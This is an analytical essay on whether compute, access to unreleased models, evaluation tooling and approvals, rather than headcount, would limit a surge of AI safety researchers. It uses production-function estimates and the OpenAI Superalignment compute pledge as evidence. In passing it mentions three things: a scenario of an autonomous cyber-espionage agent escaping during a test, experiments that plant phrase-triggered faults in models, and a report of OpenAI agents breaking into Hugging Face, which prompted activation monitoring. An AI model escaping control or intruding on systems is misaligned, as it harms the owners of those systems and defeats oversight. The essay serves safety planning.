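# Compute, Model Access and Tooling as Limits on an AI Safety Staff Surge

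## What a surge in AI safety staff is meant to do

AI safety researchers study whether AI systems could cause serious harm, why they would, and how to prevent it. Much of this work is experimental. Researchers train or alter models, give them tasks, examine their internal workings and try to break the safeguards around them. A surge is a rapid, temporary increase in the number of people doing this work during a crisis. Several groups have drawn up plans for one because they think the most dangerous period of AI development could be short and existing staff will not be enough.

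An extra researcher adds to output only if she also has computers to run experiments on, a relevant model to study, tools that work, and someone who can approve the next step. When one of these runs short, it becomes the limiting input, which means that more of it would raise output most and more of the others would add little. Most plans for a surge assume that people are the limiting input. That may be right, but the assumption is seldom tested.

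### The crunch period

The crunch period is the months or few years just before AI systems become able to transform the world, when safety work is most urgent. Older writing in the field often calls this "final crunch time" to distinguish it from a looser sense in which the whole century is crunch time. In *It's Crunch Time*, a 2026 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Ajeya Cotra, who assesses risk at the evaluation organisation METR, uses "crunch time" for a potentially short window that she expects to open within the next few years.

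Some researchers expect most of the useful work on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend) to happen in that window. They argue that nobody can tell years in advance which work will matter, because nobody knows what the decisive systems will look like. By then, developers will have solved most of the hard engineering problems, so researchers can experiment on close relatives of the systems they need to make safe and quickly learn what works. Those systems will also be capable enough to fail in realistic ways. On this view, today's research is valuable mainly because it prepares the people who will be working then.

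If that is right, access is the most important thing to prepare. A researcher outside the leading developers, however good her ideas, would have neither the relevant systems to experiment on nor a way for her findings to change the systems that go into use. Almost as important is an experimental setup in which a team can try many model designs and training schemes and study the results with interpretability tools, which are used to examine a model's internal workings. Knowledge, research habits and practice at picking up new software matter as well. Recruiting can supply these, but it cannot by itself supply the access or the experimental setup.

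Byrnes (2023), in *“Endgame Safety” for AGI*, grants that some safety work has to come at the end, since nobody can check a system's source code for bugs before the code exists, but he objects to relying on late work. He argues that ten times as many people do not make most things happen ten times faster. Conceptual research may need years, and supporting tools take time to design, build, test and debug. He adds that employers who hire very fast also reach candidates who know less and need training, and that a less careful rival may deploy first. Byrnes gives no measurements, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Whatever their size, building tools before the crunch period makes them available from its first day and avoids the risk that they may not be ready in time, however many people are hired.

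### Reserves of people

The proposal for a standing reserve grew out of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Case for emergency response teams*, Kulveit and technicalities (2022) drew on their time with Epidemic Forecasting, a research and policy effort whose members advised legislators and international bodies. (The second name is the forum handle of the researcher Gavin Leech.) They doubted that paying a team to stand by permanently would work, because the people most worth having would lose too much by waiting for an emergency. They instead proposed ALERT, a group of 30 to 50 reservists with ordinary jobs, each with a more than 90% chance of being able to switch to an emergency on two days' notice.

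The reservists would cover machine learning, biology, medicine, policy and other fields, perhaps in teams of five to ten, and would meet every year for an exercise of 7 to 14 days. A dormant institution would support them, already incorporated, with money in its account and managers on call. One person would watch for events that should trigger activation. The plan is least precise about this trigger. It proposes a clear and relatively low threshold, but a few paragraphs later it proposes a high bar for activation.

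The fullest plan for the US government is *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues. It describes seven crises that could plausibly occur within two to five years. In one, hackers steal a model with strong abilities in biological design and put it online. In another, an autonomous cyber-espionage agent escapes during a test. The report calls for a faster response than a crunch period would need, with specialists available within days or weeks to diagnose and contain an incident. It found that most such specialists work outside government.

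The existing routes into government are far slower than that. The Institute for Law & AI, whose staff co-wrote the report, and its partners give these typical times:

| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Hiring through an expedited federal route | three to six months |
| Secret clearance | several months |
| Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence | at least six months, often a year or more |
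| Moving an existing clearance to another agency | weeks or months |
| Building access, accounts and equipment | a few weeks |

Other rules narrow the pool of candidates from the outset. Only US citizens can obtain these clearances, although immigrants make up a large share of the country's top AI talent. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, one of the more promising hiring mechanisms, excludes for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is. Employees of AI companies often hold shares or options that create a conflict of interest, and most would not sell them for a few weeks of public service.

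The report's most ambitious remedy is a National AI Reserve Corps. It would recruit experts from companies, universities and nonprofits, put them through clearance before any crisis, and drill them together, perhaps twice a year. They would keep their normal jobs and serve up to 130 days a year as special government employees, a status with somewhat looser conflict-of-interest rules. The report presents this as the only one of its six recommendations that might be enough on its own.

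Finding willing people may be the easy part of a staff surge. The Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps drew more than 14,000 applications for 50 positions, many from large technology companies, according to FedScoop's *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group* (2026), which adds that the team has reportedly disbanded. The Corps is an imperfect guide because it built software for the department and did not respond to crises. The government is still interested in recruiting for AI work. Dagens' *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (2026) describes a task force for an AI emergency service that was revealed by mistake.

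### Staff with nothing to work with

The usual warning about staff surges is Brooks's law, software engineer Fred Brooks's observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop work to train newcomers, and more people have to keep one another informed.

A good reserve largely avoids the delays that Brooks's law describes, because its members know the field, know each other and have rehearsed. But even fifty people who need no training may arrive to find nothing to work with, a problem Brooks's law doesn't cover. Something similar already happens in government on a small scale. An interim clearance, which lets a recruit start before the full check is complete, can save several months, but the Institute for Law & AI and its partners heard that some agencies restrict what the holder may do so tightly that the clearance loses much of its use.

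Four inputs other than staff could hold such a team back:

- Experiment compute is the computer chips and running time available for research, as opposed to serving customers or training the next flagship model.
- Access to unreleased models, which exist inside their developer but are not available to the public, decides whether a researcher can study the systems that matter most in a crisis or only their predecessors.
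- Evaluation infrastructure is the test tasks, isolated test environments, scoring programs and software that researchers need to measure what a model does.
- Sign-off is an approval that one of a few named people or committees must give before work can go on.

Security clearances are one form of sign-off, and the Reserve Corps would obtain them early. The plan does much less about compute, model access and tooling. In one of the report's scenarios, a company's model pieces together secret details of satellite coverage from public sources. The surged experts work with the company to examine the model's logs and weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour). If the company is slow to cooperate, or its engineers are busy with the same emergency, even a cleared and rehearsed team has to wait.

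How much each input matters depends on which of three main kinds of workplace the newcomer joins. Inside a developer, she is closest to the unreleased models and the chips, but she competes with commercial teams for the chips and works under the company's own approval rules. Outsiders have little chance to prepare for some of this work. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, found that developers largely use their existing engineers to fill the jobs of building safety measures into commercial products, and that nobody can study that work outside these companies.

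At an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests other organisations' models, the newcomer depends on what each developer chooses to share. That access ranges from sending a model text and reading its replies to working inside the developer as an independent assessor, known as an embedded evaluator. In government, she needs an appointment, and often a clearance, before she can start. Her agency may have legal powers that an evaluator lacks, but other organisations still own the models and most of the tools.

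### The case that people are the scarce input

People who hire for AI safety organisations tend instead to see a shortage of staff, especially senior staff.

MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Interviewees repeatedly complained that organisations had too few experienced researchers to supervise junior ones. Each supervisor can mentor only so many people before quality drops, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore take only candidates who need little supervision, and many promising juniors never get in. Interviewees also thought AI tools were raising the hiring bar, because senior engineers catch bad machine-written code that juniors accept. Some larger organisations did have room for more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring.

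A wider review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), reached a similar result. It drew on posts and documents from roughly the previous three years and found plenty of people at entry level. Research fellowships expect to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. But research managers and senior operations staff are hard to find. The shortage of operations staff matters because one good head of operations can allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. Only an estimated 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants.

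Experience from an actual emergency supports this. Kulveit and technicalities report that the main bottleneck at Epidemic Forecasting was often a shortage of project managers, particularly ones who could also do research. They also say the group worked only because its core members already knew each other.

If supervisors are scarce, as this evidence suggests, calling up two hundred recent graduates would do little and may do harm by taking up the supervisors' time. A useful surge would call up research managers and project leads instead. Most of them already work in the field, so a reserve that draws on them partly moves the shortage from one organisation to another. A crunch period of months is too short to train new ones.

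But the two surveys are less independent than they look, because Zurek acknowledges relying heavily on material from MATS and its co-director, Ryan Kidd. MATS describes its own results as a synthesis of interview impressions. Both surveys describe ordinary hiring in a growing field, where an employer has months to find a supervisor and no emergency is under way. The COVID case does come from an emergency, but epidemic forecasters work mostly from public data and published papers, so they could begin without any company's permission. A safety team facing a dangerous unreleased model would need the company to give it access first.

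The surveys also asked about hiring. MATS set out to learn about talent needs, hiring constraints and skills gaps, and its interviewees did not rank supervisors against chips or model access. An employer short of both supervisors and compute may well mention only the supervisors when asked about recruitment. Even so, one of the resulting recommendations is to give trainees shared computing clusters and large codebases to practise on.

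## How to calculate whether more people will help

Hiring managers can report that supervisors are hard to find, but their reports do not show how much more research would follow if someone found them. Economists approach that kind of question with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. One form suits cases where an input can partly replace another. It is known as the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES:

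Y = (aL^r + (1 − a)K^r)^(1/r)

Y is output, the rate at which a team produces useful research. L is labour, the number of researchers, and K is experiment compute. Both are relative to today's level, so L = 1 is the present staff and L = 2 is twice that. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is how much output depends on researchers rather than compute at today's levels.

The exponent r determines how easily people and chips can replace each other. It is hard to interpret directly, so economists convert it into the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1 − r). When s is large, extra people can make up for missing chips, for instance by designing experiments that need fewer runs. When s is zero, they cannot, and the team needs people and chips in fixed proportion, as a bus company needs one driver for each bus on the road. Economists call inputs substitutes when s is above 1 and complements when it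 is below 1.

### A worked example

Suppose that a = 0.5 and L = K = 1, which makes output 1. The staff then doubles while the number of chips stays the same. If people and chips are perfect substitutes, r is 1 and the formula becomes a plain average, so output is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, a rise of 50%. If s is 0.5, r is −1 and output is 1/(0.5/2 + 0.5/1) = 1.33, a rise of 33%. If s is 1, r is 0 and the formula would divide by zero, but as r approaches zero it approaches L^a × K^(1−a), which gives 1.41, a rise of 41%. The table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger staff increases.

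| Elasticity of substitution (s) | 10% more staff | Twice the staff | Ten times the staff | Unlimited staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | +5.0% | +50% | +450% | no ceiling |
| 1 | +4.9% | +41% | +216% | no ceiling |
| 0.5 | +4.8% | +33% | +82% | +100% |
| 0.2 | +4.4% | +17% | +19% | +19% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Except when s = 0, adding 10% more staff raises output by almost the same amount whatever the value of s. For a very small addition, the percentage increase in output is the percentage increase in staff multiplied by a. An organisation that hires a few people at a time could therefore see every hire raise output and still learn nothing about s, which decides whether a tenfold increase in staff would raise output by 216% or by 19%. Most of the field's hiring experience comes from small additions.

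A large surge can also change which input limits output. At the start of the example, 1% more staff and 1% more compute would each raise output by 0.5%. If s is 0.2, then after the staff has doubled, another 1% of staff would add only 0.06%, while 1% more compute would add 0.94%. So even if adding people was the right choice before the surge, continuing to add them afterwards would be a mistake.

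The weight a is easier to estimate than s. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard result to estimate it from how a firm divides its spending. A firm that wants the most research for its money shifts spending between people and chips until an extra dollar on either adds the same amount of research. Labour's share of the spending then equals the percentage by which output rises when labour rises by 1%. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. With a = 1/3, doubling the staff raises output by 26% at s = 1, 20% at s = 0.5 and 10% at s = 0.2.

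People probably have a smaller weight in AI than in most sciences. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) examined 151 published models for two image-recognition tasks and estimated that a competitive firm doing this kind of research would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research, where equipment accounts for 3% to 20% of spending. The main calculation assumes s = 1, so it is evidence about the weight but not about how easily people can replace chips.

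The budget rule works only if the team's manager can move money freely between people and chips. Otherwise, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, spending shows only what the firm believes each input is worth. A safety team inside a developer may have even less control, because different parts of the company may set its headcount and its chip allocation. Where internal rules cap headcount, as MATS found at some larger organisations, labour's share of spending would understate what another researcher could add.

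### Steps that more staff cannot shorten

The CES function leaves out the order in which work has to happen. Some steps take the same time however many people are on the project. For example, nobody can study a newly trained model until its training run finishes. The effect of such steps follows Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for programs running on several processors. If the fixed steps take up a fraction f of a project's original time, and n times as many people share the rest of the work, the project goes 1/(f + (1 − f)/n) times as fast.

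If a ten-week project includes three weeks of work that can't be divided among people, f is 30%. Doubling the staff halves the other seven weeks, so the project takes 6.5 weeks, which is 1.54 times as fast. With ten times the staff, it takes 3.7 weeks. No number of people can bring it below three weeks, so the speed-up never exceeds 3.33 times.

This is the CES function again, with a = 0.7, s = 0.5 and the fixed step in place of compute. The remedy may differ, though, because more chips might shorten a training run but will not shorten a two-week wait for an outside review. Shortening the fixed step also helps more as the surge grows. Halving the three weeks makes the project 1.18 times as fast with the original staff, but 1.68 times as fast with ten times the staff, because the fixed step takes up most of the larger team's project time.

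Duplicated work makes the outlook worse. The CES function assumes that doubling every input doubles output, which is reasonable for goods, because a factory can do the same thing twice. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this need not hold for ideas. Two research teams might do the same work, and a second copy of a finding adds almost nothing. Economists often allow for this by raising research effort to a power below 1. If that power were 0.5, the 41% rise in the worked example would become a 19% rise in progress. A crisis could make duplication more likely, since many newcomers would probably start with the same few urgent questions.

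### Estimates from AI companies

The most direct attempt to measure s in AI research is Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They wanted to know whether a shortage of compute would stop AI systems that do AI research from improving themselves faster and faster, but a surge planner also needs to know s.

They assembled 27 yearly observations on four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) from 2014 to 2024. Headcounts came from the company database PitchBook. Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at the rental rate of the chips each firm was probably using.

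The method assumes that each firm chooses the cheapest mix of employees and compute that will get its research done. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, such a firm increases its compute per employee by s%. Whitfill and Wu could therefore estimate s as the slope of a line fitted through the observations, after allowing for lasting differences between the firms.

The baseline estimate of s is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for doubtful data. If that estimate is right, people and chips can easily replace each other.

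Their other version measures compute by how many experiments it allows near the scale of the firm's largest models. As those models grow, each experiment uses more chips, so the same stock of compute allows fewer of them. This version estimates s at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative s, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If s is zero, extra people add nothing unless they also get extra experiments. In the worked example with a = 0.5, doubling the staff raises output by 47% on the baseline estimate and by nothing if s is zero.

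The two versions give opposite answers because they measure the price of computation differently. Over the decade, the firms spent a shrinking share of their research budgets on wages and a growing share on computation. One version uses the price of a single computation, which fell steeply relative to wages. If firms spend a growing share on the input that is getting cheaper, they must find it easy to use in place of the other, so people and computation look like substitutes. The other version uses the price of one experiment near the scale of the largest models, which rose faster than wages because those models grew so fast. If firms spend a growing share on the input that is getting more expensive, they must be unable to do without it, so people and experiments look like complements. Which version is right depends on whether progress requires experiments near frontier scale, and spending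 records alone cannot settle that.

Whitfill and Wu give a reason to doubt each version. The version that includes the size of the firms' training runs rests on worse data than the baseline. But if the baseline were correctly specified, adding training-run size should not have changed the estimate, which fell from 2.58 to about zero.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, gives an earlier argument against the frontier-scale version. Over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell. If such experiments were the real constraint, progress in algorithms should have slowed. This seems to me a fair point against an elasticity of exactly zero, though progress might have been faster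 still with more experiments.

Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data are thin. The weakest part is research compute, which they could not observe. A press report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training, and they applied that ratio to every firm in every year. This holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant across firms and years, and they warn that the frontier-scale estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. The two sources may draw the line between research and training differently, but the gap between their figures is very large.

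Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis with other samples and other ways of calculating prices, and they describe the results as qualitatively similar. The frontier-scale estimate stays near or below zero, but the baseline estimate changes much more. It falls to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. An estimate below 1 indicates complements, but the margin of error for the 0.89 figure includes 1. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

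A planner should therefore not rely on 2.58. Values from zero to about 1 are still plausible, and with a = 0.5 they imply that doubling staff would bring a gain of anywhere from 0% to 41%.

### Applying this to safety research

These estimates cover only capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more capable, at four companies. Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for safety research.

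The closest available model is in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), which examines how a developer should divide its chips among safety research, capabilities research and customers. It assumes that half of the normal rate of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because the company learns from studying models already in use. It assumes that the other half grows with the square root of the compute devoted to it. Doubling safety's share of the chips from 5% to 10% would therefore speed up learning by about a fifth. Gan did not measure these proportions, and the model has no term for staff, so it cannot show what a surge would add.

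The method also applies to a safety team, but there are reasons to expect its values for the weight a and the elasticity s to differ from those of other teams.

Whitfill and Wu inferred the elasticity s from choices that firms made over a decade, while a surge lasts weeks or months. Forethought notes that estimates for the wider economy tend to be higher over longer periods, possibly because organisations at first run short of equipment when many workers arrive, and later find ways of working that suit the new mix. Forethought thinks the elasticity in AI research is probably only a little below 1, partly because very fast AI researchers could reorganise the work in days or weeks. Human recruits could not, so the elasticity for a human surge should be lower.

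Whether more people will help also depends on the kind of work. A researcher who writes test questions or analyses existing transcripts needs few chips, so adding people could get more of this work done. A researcher who retrains a frontier-sized model to see whether a dangerous behaviour survives needs many chips, so the frontier-scale estimate is the more relevant of the two estimates. An average across a safety team could be wrong for both kinds of work.

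Whitfill and Wu treat all workers as alike, which a surge planner should not do. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed at the effect of raising every researcher from the level of a typical employee to that of the best. Their median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are even roughly right, L should account for skill as well as headcount, and a surge made up mostly of newcomers would add less to L than its headcount.

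K can be a resource other than compute, such as the number of accounts on an unreleased model. In that case s may be close to zero, because adding researchers without accounts cannot make up for a shortage of accounts. L can include AI agents as well as people.

### Finding the limiting input in practice

Most organisations cannot estimate s from their own records. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make if they doubled only their researchers, only their compute, or both. They see this as a cheap alternative to randomly varying how much staff and compute each team gets, which would produce better evidence but cost much more.

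The answers are enough to calculate both numbers. If a manager expects 20% more progress from doubling the researchers, 50% more from doubling the compute and 100% more from doubling both, then a = 1/3 and s = 0.5 in the CES function. A quick check without algebra is to multiply the two separate gains, 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8, and compare the product with the joint gain of 2. People and compute are complements if the product is below the joint gain, and substitutes if it is above. If a manager expects less than a doubling from doubling both, the shortfall is a sign of duplicated work or of steps that neither input can shorten.

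Managers' guesses can be wrong, and they may be less accurate for large changes than for small ones. One can check them against what happens from day to day.

| What happens | Input that is probably limiting | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chips stand unused while the list of planned experiments grows | People, or working software | New staff are still in training |
| Experiments wait for chips longer than they take to run, and researchers shrink them to fit | Experiment compute | Chips cost their users nothing, so people submit jobs of little value |
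| Researchers study an older model because they have no account on the unreleased one, or they use up their rate limit (the cap on text sent and received in a given time) every day | Model access | The older model is good enough for the question |
| Researchers spend days repairing test environments and throw away results because of scoring errors | Evaluation infrastructure | Newcomers do not yet know the tools |
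| Finished plans wait for a signature | Sign-off | The plans are incomplete |
| New staff have nothing to do while senior staff work late | Supervisors | Everyone arrived in the same week |

Idle staff are the least informative of these signs because any of the other shortages can cause them, so a manager has to ask what each idle person is waiting for. Queues are more specific, but a long queue shows only that people want more of something at its current price, and inside a company it is often free. A better test is to ask what work the team would drop if its allocation fell by a tenth. If nobody would miss that work, the input is not limiting, however long the queue.

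A planner can also estimate the fraction f in Amdahl's law from project records, by counting the days each project spent on work that more people could have shared and the days it spent waiting for a run, an account or an approval. If waiting took 30% of the calendar time, even a very large surge cannot make such projects more than 3.33 times as fast.

Reserves could collect this evidence before an emergency, for instance at the yearly exercise in the ALERT proposal. If the organisers gave some teams extra people and others extra chips or earlier access to a model, and recorded what each team finished, they could roughly measure how much each input helps safety work specifically. There would be few teams and the tasks would be artificial, so the results could reveal a large difference between inputs but not a small one.

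## Compute for safety experiments

Analysing transcripts (the records of what a model wrote and did) needs far fewer chips than retraining a large model. A staff surge could therefore run out of chips for some kinds of work while others continued.

### Which safety work needs chips

Theory and threat modelling need hardly any compute. In threat modelling, researchers write down step by step how an AI system, or someone misusing one, could cause a disaster, then look for the step that would be easiest to block. Newcomers could start on either soon after they arrive, even if the queue for chips is long.

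In experiments with planted flaws, researchers train a model to have a fault, such as writing insecure code whenever it sees a certain phrase. They then test whether ordinary safety training removes the fault, or whether colleagues who don't know about it can find it. Each variation needs its own training run. If a team plants four flaws, tries three ways of removing each, and repeats every combination three times to check that the results aren't due to chance, it needs 36 runs.

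Interpretability work also uses a lot of compute. Researchers run a model on a large body of text, record its internal activations, and often train a second network to sort those activations into patterns that people can name. The compute needed grows with the size of the model and the amount of text.

Evaluations need a lot of compute when the behaviour of interest is rare. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of missing it in n attempts is (1 − 1/10,000)^n, which falls to 5% only at about 30,000 attempts. When each attempt is an AI agent working on a task for hours, the developer has to run the model for hours on each of those attempts.

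Safeguards use compute while a developer trains them and every time they run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives one of the few published figures. OpenAI released the post in August, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The company now runs small detectors on the internal activity of its strongest models at every token (a word or piece of a word) they produce. When a detector finds something worrying, larger automated investigators examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for inference (running a trained model) in the workloads it covers. By that estimate, a workload that keeps 1,000 chips busy needs about 200 more for monitoring, though OpenAI says the share varies substantially between workloads.

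The cost of a whole study is harder to find, but figures in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) imply a rough price for chips. Press reports put OpenAI's spending on cloud computing in 2025 at $16 billion. Over that year, its stock of chips grew from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s, an Nvidia data-centre chip that analysts use as a unit, to about 1.7 million. If the stock grew at a steady percentage rate, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s on average and paid about $2 per hour for each.

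At that price, a run on 250 chips for a week costs about $84,000, and 36 such runs cost about $3 million. A run on 25 chips for a day costs $1,200, and 36 of those cost about $43,000. The same experimental design can therefore cost seventy times as much on one model as on another.

### When the pool is full

Suppose a safety team has 1,000 chips to itself, and each experiment needs 250 of them for a week. The team can run four experiments at once, or 52 in a 13-week quarter. Four researchers each running one experiment a week use the whole pool. If a fifth joins and does the same kind of work, the team still completes 52 runs a quarter, and each person's share drops from 13 to about 10. With twenty researchers, each gets one run every five weeks.

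A fifth researcher can still help by preventing failed runs. If 25% of runs fail because of bugs or poor design, the team gets 39 useful results a quarter. A newcomer who checked every plan and cut the failure rate to 10% would raise that to about 47, a gain of 20% without any extra chips. The twentieth researcher could not do the same, because few failures would be left to prevent.

A crisis can also reduce the available compute just as new staff arrive. If monitoring added 20% to the compute each run needs, the same chips would support about 43 runs a quarter instead of 52. The real loss would probably be smaller, since OpenAI's estimate applies to inference, which accounts for only part of a training run's compute.

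### How a developer divides its chips

An AI developer uses chips to train new models, to serve customers, and to run experiments that show it how to train the next model. Safety experiments draw mainly on the chips set aside for experiments. In their accounts, companies usually combine training and experiments as research and development (R&D), so outsiders can seldom separate the two.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI progress, has broken down spending at three developers for which it found enough data. The last two columns of this table are calculated from its figures.

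| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D compute as a share of all compute | R&D compute as a share of all spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | 42% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 45% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 59% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of the company's projections, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative. The figures may also be out of date. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so customers may now use a larger share of its compute than in 2025.

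None of the three breakdowns has a line for safety. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising AI risks. He gives no number, and "efforts" could mean staff, money or chips. A company that tried to publish a figure would have trouble deciding what counts as safety work, because training a model to be honest about its limitations, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell.

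These figures show how small a useful safety pool could be. At $2 an hour, the 1,000 chips in the example would cost about $17.5 million a year, or 0.4% of Anthropic's R&D compute spending in 2025. A developer of that size could give a safety team four times as many chips for less than 2% of its R&D compute spending.

Safety researchers compete with other teams for the same chips. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the company would not have enough compute even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI system that solves hard problems for its users. Kantrowitz published the interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, just after OpenAI abandoned video generation to concentrate on those priorities. When compute is that short, executives decide how much safety researchers get, and the company's total compute is a poor guide to that amount.

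### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI publicly promised to give the team, over four years, 20% of the compute it had "secured to date".

The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Days later, Fortune's AI editor reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) that the team had never received anything close to 20%, according to half a dozen anonymous people familiar with its work.

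According to these people, the team instead got a much smaller amount through OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which was reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budgets could request "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects. Senior managers routinely refused the team's requests, even though the team had far less compute than its promised share. Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and that others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

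The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever did not return to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to persuade the company to give it chips. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. Leike wrote when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and was finding it harder and harder to get its research done.

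In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, but one source told Kahn that its more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of compute. In a public reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman thanked him and said that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match each new model. As Kahn describes it, the reply did not address the 20%.

In April 2026, an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz for The New Yorker gave a more specific number. According to the technology newsletter Tech Brew, the magazine found that the Superalignment team got only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes the investigation's main source as memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever. Tech Brew gives no reply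 from OpenAI to the compute figure, but it reports that an OpenAI representative seemed confused and said "That's not, like, a thing" when the magazine asked to speak with researchers working on existential safety.

The 2026 figure agrees with what Kahn's sources had said two years earlier, but both accounts may draw on some of the same people. Neither shows exactly how far OpenAI fell short, because the company never defined the pledge clearly. One of Kahn's sources said the team did not know whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Under the last reading, 1% to 2% in the first year would not have broken the pledge. The team never reached a fourth year, so no one could check whether OpenAI would have kept it.

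The pledge also covered only compute "secured to date", a fixed quantity that quickly becomes a small share when a company's compute grows about fourfold every year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, and 20% of that is 20,000. By the end of 2025, the same 20,000 would have been little more than 1% of OpenAI's compute. The calculation is rough, because the pledge dates from July 2023 and "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received.

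A surge plan that depends on a developer's chips would need a more exact promise. It could specify the number of chip-hours per week, the type of chip, who may refuse a request and how soon they must answer. Quarterly budgets are too slow for an emergency. A safety team that doubled in the third week of a quarter would wait ten weeks for the next budget, and until then would depend on extra requests like those OpenAI's managers kept refusing.

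OpenAI's recent commitments contain no percentage. In August 2026 it said it would continue to "invest aggressively" in alignment research. In November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the newsletter writer thezvi. One of them, Apollo Research, is to put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI has promised it the tools and compute it needs for independent testing. A promise based on need could serve a team better than a percentage if OpenAI and Apollo agree on what the tests need.

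### Renting chips elsewhere

Safety researchers do not have to rely on AI developers for chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It roughly estimates that the total in operation is equivalent to 16 million H100s.

Equipping fifty outside researchers who each needed the 250-chip run every week would take 12,500 chips, less than 0.1% of that total. The cost is a bigger obstacle. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% during the year, which would raise the $2 estimate to $2.60. At that price, the fifty researchers would spend about $71 million a quarter, or $1.4 million each. The actual cost would probably be higher, because a new customer would not get OpenAI's bulk prices.

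That is more than most research charities could pay at short notice, but a government or a large foundation could. Grants of cash or cloud credits would work for this kind of research if they were large enough. A $100,000 credit would pay for more than sixty of the small one-day runs, but not for a single week-long run on 250 chips.

Safety funders are competing for chips with buyers who have far more money. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of one data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of another. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their stock every year while the world total triples. Their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. A funder who waited until a crunch period to start renting might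 find far less compute on the market than there is now.

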